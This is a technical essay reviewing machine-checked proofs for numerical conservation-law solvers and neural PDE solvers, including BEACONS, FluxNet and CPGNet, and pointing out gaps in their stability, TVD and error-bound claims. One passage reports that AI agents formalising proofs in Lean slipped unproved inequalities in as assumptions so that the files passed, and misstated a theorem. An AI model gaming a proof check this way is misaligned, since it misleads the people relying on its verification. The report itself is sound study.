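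The last column matters because the prover's sufficient conditions for the TVD property include concavity, meaning that the graph never bends upwards. Superbee's graph bends upwards at r = 1, where its slope changes from 0 to 1, yet Gorard and Hakim list a TVD proof for it. The conclusion is true, since superbee satisfies Sweby's standard TVD bounds, but it cannot follow from a condition that superbee fails. One possible explanation is that superbee's second derivative is zero everywhere except at its corners, where it does not exist, so a check based on symbolic differentiation could miss a corner.

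A limiter can also meet the prover's conditions without being TVD. Sweby's bounds require φ(r) to be at most 2r and at most 2. The function min(10r, 1) meets the prover's conditions, but at r = 0.1 it equals 1, while Sweby's bound is 0.2. If four neighbouring cells hold 0, 0, 0.1 and 1.1, and the pattern moves right by half a cell per step, the standard second-order scheme with this limiter changes the third value to −0.075, creating a dip. Reducing φ to 0.2 gives 0.025 instead. None of the four limiters in the paper has this fault.

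### Stability and entropy in exact arithmetic

Whether the proofs establish stability depends on the theorem behind them. For a linear system, real eigenvalues and the CFL condition are enough for stability, because the eigenvectors split the system into separate waves, each moving at constant speed, and the Lax–Friedrichs update takes a weighted average of neighbouring values in each wave. The same conditions are enough for a single nonlinear equation such as Burgers', because raising a neighbour's value can never lower the new value.

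Gorard and Hakim state their stability theorem for an arbitrary hyperbolic system. In a nonlinear system, the eigenvectors change from place to place, so waves interact and no fixed decomposition separates them. *Conditional a priori error estimates of finite volume and Runge-Kutta discontinuous Galerkin* (2025) describes control of total variation as a "fundamental obstacle" to proving convergence for such systems, and known results apply only to special ones. Mathematicians have proved that some sequence of ever finer Lax–Friedrichs solutions converges for the isentropic Euler equations, which are closely related to the isothermal ones, but the theory gives no error estimate once shocks are present.

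Part of the difficulty is resonance between a moving shock and the grid. *An Instability of the Godunov Scheme* constructs a system of two equations in which this resonance causes large oscillations in a standard finite-volume method, and *BV instability for the Lax-Friedrichs scheme* treats a related effect. Both examples concern total variation, while Gorard and Hakim claim L² stability, which limits the sum of squares, so the examples don't directly contradict the theorem. But they show that real wave speeds and a small enough time step cannot rule out every kind of oscillation in a nonlinear system.

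The evidence for physical validity is also indirect. None of the properties that *BEACONS* lists concerns entropy or positive density. For example, suppose that q in Burgers' equation starts at −1 everywhere on the left and 1 everywhere on the right. The two halves move apart, and the physical solution fills the gap with a smooth ramp. With Roe's flux, the jump instead stays where it is forever. The averaged matrix is the average of −1 and 1, which is 0, so the smoothing term vanishes and every face has flux ½. This solution conserves the total, satisfies the jump condition and has real wave speeds, but it is not the physical one.

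The Lax–Friedrichs flux avoids the problem. After one step, the two cells next to the jump both hold 0, and the ramp begins to form. It also keeps the density of an isothermal gas positive in exact arithmetic, because the update for density is

new density = ½(1 + w(L)Δt/Δx) × ρ(L) + ½(1 − w(R)Δt/Δx) × ρ(R)

where L and R now stand for the cell's two neighbours. Under the CFL condition the gas itself moves less than one cell per step, so both weights are positive. A prover could check this property directly.

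Entropy needs a longer argument, such as the one in *Convergence analysis of structure-preserving schemes for the multicomponent compressible Euler flows* (2026) for a Lax–Friedrichs scheme and a mixture of gases. The paper shows that the scheme never destroys physical entropy at any face, then sums over the faces to get an inequality for the whole grid. Its estimate of the remaining oscillations also requires the curvature of the entropy function to stay above a fixed positive number, however fine the grid. This lower bound follows partly from an assumption. The argument treats time as continuous and arithmetic as exact.

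### Rounding

Gorard and Hakim describe their framework as fully respecting the algebraic structure of floating-point arithmetic, which is true of the order of operations in the generated code. But the theorems they rely on are stated for real arithmetic, and they derive no bound on rounding error. Some of the prover's rewrite rules also change floating-point results, and one is false even for real numbers.

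| Rewrite rule | Example | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, y) becomes ½(x + y − \|x − y\|) | x = 10³⁰, y = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ax + bx becomes (a + b)x | a = 2, b = −1, x = 10³⁰⁸ | Infinity | 10³⁰⁸ |
| √(x × x) becomes x | x = −1 | 1 | −1 |

The "after" column assumes 64-bit numbers. In the first row, 10³⁰ + 1 and 10³⁰ − 1 both round to 10³⁰, so their difference is 0. In the second, 2 × 10³⁰⁸ is too large for the format and overflows to infinity, and subtracting 10³⁰⁸ still gives infinity. The third rule is correct only when x is not negative.

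Because of these rules, the proofs cannot be read as statements about the rounded calculation, but none of this shows that any of the listed results is wrong. The first two rules are valid in exact arithmetic, and the properties concern exact formulas. The square-root rule is harmless when it simplifies a positive constant such as the thermal speed, or a pair of eigenvalues of the form b ± √(x²), where a wrong sign only swaps the two.

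The difference can matter in extreme conditions. Take an isothermal gas with thermal speed 1 and a time step of half a cell width. A cell with density 1 lies between two cells with density 10⁻²⁰, and all the gas is at rest. In exact arithmetic, the Lax–Friedrichs update gives the middle cell a density of 10⁻²⁰, the average of its neighbours, so the density stays positive as the formula above promises. With 64-bit numbers, the difference 1 − 10⁻²⁰ rounds to 1. The program then calculates a mass flux of 1 out through each face, and the new density is

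1 − ½ × (1 + 1) = 0

The momentum is also 0. On the next step, the program evaluates m²/ρ as 0/0, which gives "not a number" and spreads to the neighbouring cells. With 32-bit numbers, a density ratio of about 100 million is enough to cause this failure. Practical codes often guard against it by imposing a minimum density, but that changes the scheme, so someone would have to check conservation again.

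A proof about rounding error in such a solver would need a range for the stored values and a bound on how errors spread. These two parts made up most of the string proof, and neither follows from the conditions the Racket prover checks.

### What the proofs ask readers to trust

The Racket prover produces executable proofs that anyone can rerun, but a rerun applies the same rewrite rules and so cannot reveal a false one. The trusted base therefore includes every rule, the code that computes derivatives and eigenvalues, the code that checks each condition, and the theorems that connect those conditions to stability or the TVD property. For the running solver, it also includes the code generator, the compiler and the hardware.

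In a proof assistant, most of these would be outside the trusted base. A rewrite rule would have to be proved before anyone could use it. Lean's library, for instance, proves that √(x²) equals x only when x is nonnegative, and anyone applying the theorem has to prove that condition each time. The superbee proof would have stopped at the concavity step. The step from the conditions to the TVD property would also need a formal proof, and trying to write one would reveal the counterexample min(10r, 1).

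If the work moved to Lean, people would still have to check the formal statements. Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, had AI agents translate paper proofs about numerical methods into Lean. Without explicit instructions, the agents sometimes added an inequality to the theorem as an assumption when they should have proved it. Lean accepted the files because a theorem with an extra assumption can still be valid. In another case, an agent stated a convergence theorem for complex matrices when the source concerned real ones, and corrected it only after an expert pointed out the mismatch. Tekriwal and colleagues found that agents were effective at filling in local proofs once experts had fixed the definitions and statements, but unreliable at designing these themselves.

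When a claim turns out to be false, the Lean library of Fountoulakis and colleagues requires its agents to prove a formal counterexample and then prove a corrected statement under a separate name. Neither counts as a proof of the original claim. For the isothermal Euler equations, the states (1, 0) and (2, 2) would be the counterexample, and the matrix built from density-weighted velocities would give the correction. The library's finite-volume material so far comes mainly from the first four chapters of LeVeque's textbook, which deal largely with linear equations. Flux limiters and Roe's method for nonlinear systems come later in the book.

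## The same pipeline applied to neural networks that solve equations

In February 2026, Gorard and Hakim, joined by James Juno, extended their pipeline from solvers to neural networks. *BEACONS* describes this work, the most direct attempt so far to carry proofs about solvers over to networks. The user enters an equation, a starting state and the size of a network. The pipeline generates a conventional solver, runs it to produce training data, trains a network on it, and searches for a proof of an upper bound on the network's largest error.

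A BEACONS network takes a time and a position as input and returns the solution there, such as the density of a gas. It doesn't step forward from one moment to the next, so it has no CFL condition to meet. Each network learns the solution for only one starting state, so a different starting state requires a new network.

### Networks as numerical methods

Many solvers approximate the unknown solution by adding up fixed functions, such as small bumps centred on different grid points, each multiplied by a coefficient that the solver calculates. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) has a similar form:

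u(t, x) ≈ b + w₁ × σ(a₁t + c₁x + d₁) + … + w_N × σ(a_N t + c_N x + d_N)

Here N is the number of neurons, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and training determines all the other numbers. BEACONS sets σ to tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. If training changed only the w's, the network would again be a sum of fixed functions with adjustable coefficients. Gorard, Hakim and Juno therefore see networks as generalizing classical numerical methods and as open to the same kind of analysis.

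Their analysis starts from a theorem that Mhaskar and Poggio (2016) state in *Deep vs. Shallow Networks*. Suppose a function of d variables has n continuous derivatives. The best network with one hidden layer of N neurons then approximates it with a largest error of at most

constant × N^(−n/d)

provided that σ is infinitely differentiable and isn't a polynomial on any interval. For a wave on a line, d is 2, because the solution depends on time and one position. If the solution has four continuous derivatives, doubling the number of neurons cuts the bound to a quarter. With one continuous derivative, doubling cuts it by only about 30%.

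To use the theorem, one has to know how smooth the solution is, and the equation supplies this in advance. In a conservation law ∂u/∂t + ∂f(u)/∂x = 0, each value u travels at the constant speed f′(u), so one can follow it along a straight line from the starting state u₀. Where fast values start behind slow ones, their lines eventually meet and a shock forms. This first happens at the time

t∞ = 1 / max(−f″(u₀(x)) × u₀′(x))

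where the maximum is over all starting positions x. If the maximum is zero or less, no shock ever forms. In Burgers' equation f″ is 1, so a wave that starts as −sin x, with a steepest downward slope of −1, breaks at time 1. Until then the solution keeps as many continuous derivatives as the starting state had.

This calculation needs no training data, so it can show how smooth the wave is at time 0.9 even if the network trained only on times up to 0.3. The theorem therefore applies at the later time too. *BEACONS* uses this argument to support its claim that it can bound errors far from the training data, where networks are usually least reliable. Once a shock has formed, the bound for a single network no longer shrinks as N grows. One remedy in the paper is to use a separate network for each smooth stretch, along with functions that track the positions of the shocks between stretches.

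### Composing networks to contain shocks

The other remedy is a deep network made of smaller ones. BEACONS writes the solution as a composition f(g(t, x)) and trains one network to approximate f and another to approximate g. Let e_f and e_g be their largest errors, and suppose that a change in the input of f changes its output by at most L times as much. Then

largest error of the composition ≤ e_f + L × e_g

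In the proof, the error in f's input contributes at most L × e_g, and replacing f by its network adds at most e_f. Mhaskar and Poggio had already used this kind of argument for functions of many variables built from functions of two. For eight variables arranged in a tree, it improves the exponent from n/8 to n/2. BEACONS uses composition to contain shocks by putting the jump into g and choosing an f with a small L, which should shrink g's large error. One suggested choice is f(y) = arcsinh(y)/C and g = sinh(C × u), which gives L = 1/C.

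The inequality is correct for any two networks with known errors, as long as e_f covers every input that g's network might produce. But a calculation that is not in the paper shows that its error bound at a jump is always at least half the height of the jump. If the solution jumps by J, g must jump by at least J/L, because f stretches differences by at most a factor of L. A tanh network is continuous, so its error on one side of g's jump must be at least half the height of that jump, or J/(2L). Multiplying by L gives at least J/2, whatever f is. With the arcsinh choice, a larger C makes the bound worse. For a jump from 0 to 1, L × e_g is at least sinh(C)/(2C), which is 0.59 when C is 1 and 7.4 when C is 5.

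### The experiments

Gorard, Hakim and Juno tested their networks on linear advection, Burgers' equation and the compressible Euler equations, which describe a gas through its mass, momentum and energy. They ran each in one and two space dimensions. They trained the networks on the first third of a simulation and had them predict the rest. For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks of the same size on the same data.

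| Problem | Layers × neurons per layer | Proved bound | Largest error, BEACONS | Largest error, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advection, 1D | 6 × 64 | 0.904 | 0.782 | 1.076 |
| Advection, 1D | 8 × 128 | 0.707 | 0.633 | 1.003 |
| Advection, 2D | 8 × 128 | 1.260 | 0.938 | 1.031 |
| Burgers', 1D | 6 × 64 | 1.484 | 0.987 | 1.311 |
| Burgers', 1D | 8 × 128 | 1.260 | 1.028 | 1.307 |
| Burgers', 2D | 8 × 128 | 1.260 (smooth parts only) | 0.596 | 0.977 |
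| Euler, 1D (density) | 6 × 64 | 0.904 | 0.423 | 0.444 |
| Euler, 1D (density) | 8 × 128 | 0.707 | 0.524 | 0.452 |
| Euler, 2D (density) | 8 × 128 | 1.260 | 0.310 | 0.546 |

The errors are normalized. The paper gives one error for the final frame and one for all predicted frames, and the table lists the larger. Where the paper proves separate bounds for smooth and non-smooth parts of the solution, the table lists the larger bound.

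The BEACONS networks had a smaller maximum error than the ordinary networks in eight of the nine comparisons. Maximum error is a harsh measure near a shock, because putting the front slightly in the wrong place produces an error as large as the jump itself. The advantage was clearer in the L² error, which adds up squared errors over the whole grid. In the final frame of the two-dimensional tests, the ordinary networks' L² errors were 4 to 14 times as large as those of the BEACONS networks. An ordinary network gradually turned a moving disk into an egg shape, while the BEACONS network kept it round.

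The BEACONS networks also conserved totals better than the ordinary networks. In the final frame of the one-dimensional tests, their conservation errors were 2.4 to 85 times smaller. This improvement was measured but not proved. Unlike a finite-volume solver, a BEACONS network has no fluxes that cancel between cells, and the pipeline's conservation proofs apply only to the solver that produced the training data.

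For the Euler equations, even that solver is unverified, and the bounds in those rows assume that it is correct. The bounds are identical to those for advection. *BEACONS* explains that this is because the equation for density reduces to linear advection when the gas velocity is constant. But the velocity isn't constant in the one-dimensional test, a standard shock tube. The gas starts at rest, and the pressure difference drives part of it to a speed of about 0.93.

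In the two-dimensional Burgers' test, the prover found no bound for the non-smooth parts. It had analysed the limit of infinite time, in which the shock fades, but the simulation ends at time 1, when the shock is still there. Comparing the network's overall error with the bound for smooth parts therefore proves nothing about the shock.

### What the proved bound depends on

All nine BEACONS networks stayed below the bounds in the table. Six of the nine ordinary networks did too, although they lack the composed structure that is supposed to produce the bounds. The prover's inputs help explain this. According to *BEACONS*, the prover uses the properties of the flux and the starting state, along with the network's hyperparameters (its width, depth and maximum number of training steps). It does not use the trained weights or the final training loss.

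The numbers point the same way. Every bound that the paper reports fits the formula

bound = 4 × M^(−1/k), with k equal to 4, 5 or 6

where M is the number of layers times the number of neurons per layer. (The paper doesn't print this formula, but it reproduces the reported values to within a millionth or so.) For one-dimensional advection k is 4, so 384 neurons give 0.9036 and 1,024 neurons give 0.7071. Nothing in the formula depends on the weights, so a network gets the same bound whether its training succeeded or failed.

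The bound cannot apply to every network of a given size, since adding 100 to a network's final offset would make all its answers wrong by about 100. The underlying theorem guarantees only that some network of that size has a small error. Mhaskar and Poggio describe their estimate as "blind to the process by which the approximation is accomplished". They also note that the constant in front of N^(−n/d) depends on the derivatives of σ and of the function being approximated, so their theorem doesn't justify a constant of 4 for every problem.

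The bound has a problem even if it is taken to describe only the best possible weights. The theorem requires at least one continuous derivative, but all six test problems start with jumps. As shown above, no continuous network can follow a jump from 0 to 1 with a largest error below 0.5. Yet for one-dimensional advection with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, the formula gives 4 × 10,000^(−1/4), or 0.4. If the prover uses the same formula at that size, it will certify an accuracy that no choice of weights can reach.

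The bound also has no term for rounding, and the training code relies on an external library, kann, that the proofs do not cover.

### From the best weights to the trained ones

Gorard, Hakim and Juno write that the network will come within a bounded distance of a physically valid solution "in the limit of infinite epochs (and infinite training data)". They do not claim that finite training finds the best weights. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the experiments used at most 50.

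It isn't clear that the guarantee holds even in the limit, because none of the paper's theorems is about training. The paper mentions setting every weight to zero as an example of how training might begin. A tanh network that starts this way returns the same constant for every input, however long it trains and however much data it has. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. With all weights at zero, every hidden neuron outputs 0, so a small change in the weights after the hidden layer has no effect. Those later weights are also 0, so changing the earlier ones has no effect either. Training therefore changes only the final offset, which is the same for every input.

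In the one-dimensional advection test, such a network would learn to output the average of its training data, about 0.58. Since the true solution is always 0 or 1, its largest error would be 0.58, which is below both proved bounds for that problem. Practical programs avoid this by starting from random weights, but that doesn't guarantee that training will find the best weights.

Extrapolation adds another difficulty. The theorem implies that a good network exists for the whole simulation, but data from the first third isn't enough to identify it, because many networks give the same results over that period and different ones later. *BEACONS* makes this point about function fitting in general. The good predictions it reports are evidence that the design works on these problems, but they don't follow from the error bound.

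Earlier work had found the same gap between the best network and the trained one. In *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, Adcock and Dexter (2020) trained networks on functions covered by strong approximation theorems, and the networks did relatively poorly. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) proved that methods that learn from sample values cannot, in general, achieve the rates given by approximation theorems.

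*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) gives sharper limits and extends them to networks that map functions to functions. For the class of functions that networks with n weights can approximate to within n^(−α), no method that uses only N sample values can guarantee a largest error that shrinks faster than about N^(−1/d), however large α is. With two space dimensions and time, d is 3, so halving the guaranteed error takes at least about eight times as many samples. The theorem covers ReLU networks, in which σ replaces negative numbers by zero, so it doesn't apply directly to tanh networks. An equation also provides information that samples alone do not. Still, any proof about a trained network has to account for the gap between what networks can approximate and what can be learned from samples.

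Some methods close this gap, but they have limitations. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) proves that, for certain networks and a suitable loss, any weights that minimize the loss achieve a near-optimal rate. Training changes only the final layer of these networks, so they are sums of fixed functions, as in a classical method. Adcock and Dexter also found a strategy that closes the gap, but its guarantee only matches those of the best existing schemes.

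### Checking a network after training

An alternative is to check the weights after training has finished. Most work of this kind concerns physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which learn from the equation itself. A network's residual is the amount left over when the network is substituted into the equation. For Burgers' equation, this is ∂u/∂t + u × ∂u/∂x, which is zero wherever a smooth solution is exact. Training reduces the residual at a set of sample points, along with the errors in the starting state and at the boundaries. *BEACONS* criticizes PINNs on the grounds that penalties for unphysical results can block the path from one set of valid weights to a better one.

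*Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that a small loss at the sample points doesn't certify the solution. A network with one neuron shows why. Suppose Burgers' equation starts at −1 on the left of the origin and 1 on the right, and the network is tanh(1,000,000 × x). The network matches the starting state almost everywhere and doesn't change over time, much like the unphysical standing jump that Roe's flux produces. Its residual is practically zero except within about 0.00002 of the origin. On the interval from −1 to 1, 10,000 random sample points have about a four-in-five chance of missing that strip, and the loss is then close to zero. But the true solution spreads out into a ramp, so next to the origin the network is wrong by almost 1.

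*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) instead bounds the residual at every point. Its program, ∂-CROWN, takes the trained weights and encloses each nonlinear function in the network between two straight lines. It combines these lines layer by layer to get upper and lower limits on the network's output, its derivatives and finally the residual. The limits are loose over a large region, so the program splits the region into pieces, each time splitting the piece where the limits are furthest from the sampled values. It made 2 million splits for each residual.

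| Equation | Largest squared residual in a million samples | Certified limit | Running time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' (with viscosity) | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The last network models the movement of contaminants through groundwater. With 10,000 samples, its largest squared residual appeared to be 0.0011. With a million samples, the estimate rose to 21.09, and the certificate shows that the true maximum is at most slightly higher. Unlike the BEACONS bound, this bound depends on the weights and can reveal that training has failed. However, certification is slow. The Burgers' network has only eight hidden layers of 20 neurons, and it took about 13 minutes to train and three days to certify.

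A limit on the residual still does not limit the distance from the true solution, and Eiras and colleagues offer no formal guarantee about that distance. They did compare the two for Burgers' equation, using networks from different stages of training, and found a correlation.

Bounding the error using the residual requires a stability theorem about the equation. Write a linear equation as Bu = s, where B stands for the derivatives and other operations on the left-hand side. The error, which is the true solution minus the network, then satisfies B(error) = residual. If B never shrinks a function by more than a factor of C, the error is at most C times the residual, when the size of each is measured suitably. *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* (Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban, 2025) calculates both upper and lower bounds of this kind.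 The calculation needs only the network's outputs and makes no assumptions about its design or training. *Certified machine learning* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2022) derives a rigorous upper bound on the prediction error for ordinary differential equations, which involve rates of change in time only.

Ernst and colleagues develop their method for elliptic and parabolic equations, which describe steady states and diffusion, so it doesn't cover the shock-forming equations in the BEACONS tests. The solution jumps at a shock, so the derivatives in the residual don't exist there. A proof would also have to check entropy as well as the residual to rule out unphysical solutions.

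Checks after training could still provide some of the bounds used in the composition inequality. In the arcsinh design, f is a known function of one variable, so a program could bound the error of the network trained to approximate f over a whole interval with little computation. The network for g is much harder to check because g contains the unknown solution, so bounding e_g means bounding the error in solving the original equation.

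## A trained network inside a conservative solver

A BEACONS network replaces the whole solver, so the solver's proof of conservation no longer applies. The alternative is to keep the finite-volume update and train a network to compute one part of it, usually the flux through each face between cells. The rest of the solver stays ordinary code, and some of the solver's guarantees hold whatever the network's weights are.

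### Conservation

Suppose three cells on a ring hold the values 1, 2 and 4, a badly trained network returns face fluxes of 7, −3 and 100, and the step ratio Δt/Δx is 0.1. The update subtracts 0.1 × (right flux − left flux) from each cell.

| Cell | Old value | Flux through left face | Flux through right face | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | 100 | −8.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 | 7 | 13.3 |

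The fluxes are nonsense and one value has become negative, but the total is still 7 because the face fluxes cancel, as in any finite-volume solver. The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so it covers every network, trained or untrained. It does require both cells to use the same number for the face they share. *FluxNet* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a network that also moves material between cells further apart.

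Rounding can still make the total drift. Ignoring products of rounding errors, one step changes it by at most

u × sum over the cells of (|new value| + 2 × |Δt/Δx × (right flux − left flux)|)

where u is the unit roundoff. In the example this is about 65u, or 4 millionths with 32-bit numbers. (The error in storing 0.1 does no harm, because the same stored number multiplies every flux.) The formula holds for any weights, but its value depends on the fluxes, so a network that returns huge fluxes can damage the total even though they would cancel in exact arithmetic. If a flux overflows to infinity, the total becomes "not a number".

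Rounding can also push the total steadily in one direction. A common three-stage time-stepping method ends by adding a third of the old state to two thirds of an intermediate one. Both fractions round up in 32-bit arithmetic, so they add up to 1 + 2⁻²⁵, as *A wider state, not wider arithmetic, for single-precision time integration* (2026) points out. Every step therefore inflates the total by about 3 parts in 100 million, or 3% after a million steps. Storing each coefficient as a pair of 32-bit numbers cuts the excess to 2⁻⁴⁹.

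A solver can conserve the total and still be inaccurate. Lan and colleagues compared three versions of FluxNet on a substance that drifts and spreads along a line. All three conserved the total to within about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The version with unrestricted fluxes had a mean error of 0.0167, against 0.0014 for a version that limits what can leave each cell. Its error also varied so much between training runs that the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

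### Stability

Nasser and Adcroft (2026), in *Design principles for stable and generalizable data-driven discretizations*, trained small networks to supply the fluxes for a pattern moving at constant speed. Two of these networks were trained on the same step-shaped data and differed only in their random starting weights. Both conserve the total by construction. Given a sine wave, one blew up after a few time steps, while the other remained stable but turned it into something close to a square wave.

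In the simplest case, a proof of stability needs one number from the trained weights. Suppose the network supplies a flux f(u) that depends on a single cell's value u, and the slope of f is always between 0 and S. Let each face use the value in the cell to its left. The fluxes through a cell's two faces then differ by s times the difference between that cell's value and its left neighbor's, for some s between 0 and S. The update is therefore the one given earlier for a pattern moving at constant speed, with sΔt/Δx in place of ν. It is a weighted average, and therefore stable, whenever Δt is at most Δx/S. If the slope of f can be negative, the Lax–Friedrichs flux gives a weighted average under the same limit, with S bounding the slope's absolute value. One proof with S as a variable covers all such networks, so a newly trained network requires only a new value of S.

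Finding S exactly can be hard. Consider the tiny network

f(u) = 0.8 × relu(u) − 0.5 × relu(−u)

where relu replaces negative numbers by zero. Its slope is 0.8 for positive u and 0.5 for negative u, so S is 0.8. A deep network can have far too many straight pieces to inspect one by one. A common shortcut multiplies the norms of the layers' weight matrices, where the norm is the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Here the hidden layer's weights are 1 and −1, with norm √2, and the output weights are 0.8 and −0.5, with norm √0.89. The product is about 1.33.

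With cells 0.01 wide, the true bound permits a time step of 0.0125 and the shortcut permits about 0.0075. The shortcut is safe, but the solver takes two thirds more steps. The shortcut's overestimate of the slope compounds with depth and would reach a factor of about 13 for five such networks in a row. A proof also has to show that rounding hasn't made the computed norms too small.

A slope bound does not guarantee stability if the network computes the face flux directly from several neighbouring cells, as Nasser and Adcroft's networks do. For example, averaging the physical fluxes on the two sides gives a face flux with a modest slope but an unstable scheme. For a face flux that depends on two cells, it is sufficient to also require that the flux never falls when the left value rises and never rises when the right value rises.

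Systems of equations can fail in another way. Suppose a network learns the flux (q, −p) for a pair of quantities (p, q). The flux's Jacobian has norm 1, but the wave speeds are imaginary. With the Lax–Friedrichs flux, a ripple of some wavelength grows by a factor of √(1 + (Δt/Δx)²) at every step, which is 12% when Δt is half of Δx. Shortening the time step reduces the growth per step but never stops it.

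Liu, Zhang and Gelb (2026), in *Parametric Hyperbolic Conservation Laws*, rule this out through the design of the network. One network represents a convex function η of the state, which plays the part of entropy, and the gradient of η becomes the new variable v. A second network turns v into a single number φ(v), and the gradient of φ is the flux. The flux's Jacobian is then

(matrix of second derivatives of φ) × (matrix of second derivatives of η)

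Both matrices are symmetric, and the second is positive definite if η is strictly convex. Their product then has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, so the learned system is hyperbolic for any weights that keep η strictly convex. As printed, the construction forces the hidden layers' weights to be nonnegative but not the output layer's, and a negative output weight could make η curve downwards. A proof assistant would not accept the convexity claim until someone added the missing condition on the output weights. The same group's earlier method, in *Neural Entropy-stable conservative flux form neural networks for learning hyperbolic conservation laws* (2025), only encourages the necessary symmetry during training.

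The learned wave speeds can be real numbers and still be too large for the fixed time step that Liu and colleagues use. They therefore cap the estimated speed at the CFL limit, a fix they call "merely a workaround". The cap reduces the smoothing at the cell face but does not slow the learned waves, so the time step may still be too long.

Shaffer, Koohy and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Learning Improves Geometry Generalization in Neural PDEs*, build a slope limit into the network itself. Their method solves steady-state problems, so the purpose of the limit is to guarantee a unique solution, not a stable time step. The model adds a learned flux to ordinary diffusion of strength ε, and the learned part must not be steep enough to cancel the diffusion. The condition printed in the paper seems to have ε in the wrong place. With one unknown, the equation has the form

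εKu + g(u) = source

where g is the learned part and C bounds its slope, and the printed condition becomes εC < K. If ε is 0.1, K is 1 and g(u) is −0.1u, the condition holds, because 0.01 is less than 1. But the two terms on the left cancel, leaving an equation with either no solution or infinitely many. The condition C < εK would exclude this case.

### Valid values and entropy

Replacing a negative density with zero changes the total, which rises from 7 to 15.3 in the three-cell example. Baba, Bayen and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Neural Network Solver for First Order Hyperbolic Nonlinear PDEs*, clip values to the allowed range in this way and acknowledge that clipping breaks conservation. They found that omitting clipping made little difference to accuracy, but their theoretical analysis requires it.

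FluxNet instead limits how much can leave a cell. For a quantity with a lower limit,

amount sent to a neighbour = (value − lower limit) × α × that neighbour's share

The network sets α, which is strictly between 0 and 1, and the shares, which are positive and add up to 1. A cell therefore never loses more than it has available and never receives a negative amount, so the lower limit holds for any weights. If the limit is zero, conservation implies that no cell can hold more than the total. The three cells would stay between 0 and 7, so the solution could oscillate but not blow up.

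This proof also assumes exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, α can round to 1, and the rounded shares can add up to slightly more than 1, so a cell could fall just below the limit. Lan and colleagues found no negative depths in their shallow-water tests.

Limiting what can enter a cell guarantees an upper limit in the same way, but FluxNet has no proof that both limits hold at once. For traffic density, which must stay between 0 and 1, FluxNet averages two updates, one that keeps the density from falling below 0 and one that keeps it from exceeding 1. Training encourages the two updates to agree. The density still fell below 0 at about 0.6% of points, by about 0.001 on average, and exceeded 1 at about 0.01% of points.

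Entropy is harder to build in. Liu and colleagues prove that their scheme never increases the total of η, an entropy function the network learns from data (mathematicians usually define entropy with the opposite sign to physicists). The proof treats time as continuous, so it doesn't cover the time steps the program takes. The network may also not learn the correct entropy function, as Liu and colleagues note, so a guarantee about η may not apply to the entropy of the real fluid.

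The method still worked well in tests. After training on smooth waves from Burgers' equation up to time 0.1, it correctly predicted the shock that had formed by time 1. It did so even when the noise in the training data was as large as the average signal.

Baba and colleagues do not build in an entropy condition. One of their training methods checks the conservation law in integrated form, and they report that the networks still found the physical solution. This result is experimental and not guaranteed by the method, because unphysical solutions can also satisfy the integrated law. For Burgers' equation, both the correct ramp and the standing jump that Roe's flux produces satisfy the integrated law.

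### Whether the flux is the right one

A learned flux can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Suppose a pattern should move at speed 1, but the network has learned f(u) = 0.8u. With a suitable time step, the solver conserves the total, remains stable, keeps positive values positive and satisfies every entropy condition, but the pattern moves at 80% of the correct speed.

If the true flux is known and there is only one unknown quantity, a standard theorem limits the damage. Starting from the same state, the exact solutions for two fluxes differ at time t by at most

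t × (largest difference between the fluxes' slopes) × (total variation of the starting state)

where the difference between solutions is the area between their graphs. For a single step of height 1 and speeds of 1 and 0.8, the bound is 0.2t, which is exactly the area by which the slower step lags. Someone could check the slope difference for a trained network over the whole range of possible values, and the known equation would serve as the specification. Baba and colleagues also trained a network on drone recordings of highway traffic. There the data are the only source for the flux, so there is no correct formula to compare it with.

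Nasser and Adcroft demonstrate that cell averages do not determine the correct flux, which is a further obstacle for a network that supplies face fluxes. Suppose that three neighbouring cells have averages of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the profile moves right by half a cell per step. If the profile is a straight ramp, the material crossing the middle cell's right face averages 0.625. If the profile is a step in the middle of that cell, the material averages 1. The network receives the same three numbers in both cases, so no choice of weights can give the correct flux in both.

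### A graph network for supersonic flow

The most ambitious recent design of this kind is CPGNet, which Jiang, Lv and Chen (2026), in *A Structure-Preserving Graph Neural Solver for Parametric Hyperbolic Conservation Laws*, introduced in April. It predicts two-dimensional supersonic gas flow around obstacles. The simulation points form a graph, with edges between neighbours, and each time step has four stages:

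1. Encoders turn the gas state at each point, the position of the point and the directions to its neighbours into lists of numbers.
2. Twelve layers repeatedly update these lists by exchanging information along the edges.
3. A decoder predicts the density, velocity and pressure on both sides of each face, and the Rusanov flux (a version of the Lax–Friedrichs flux that uses the local wave speed) turns each pair of states into a face flux.
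4. The program multiplies each flux by the time step and a geometric weight, then subtracts it from one cell and adds it to the other.

Here the network supplies the states that go into the flux formula, but not the formula itself. The fluxes assigned to the two sides of a face are equal and opposite, and Jiang and colleagues describe conservation as guaranteed by construction. But cells have different areas, so each flux should be weighted by the length of the face divided by the area of the cell. CPGNet learns this weight separately for each direction, and nothing in the published equations forces the two weights to be consistent with each other.

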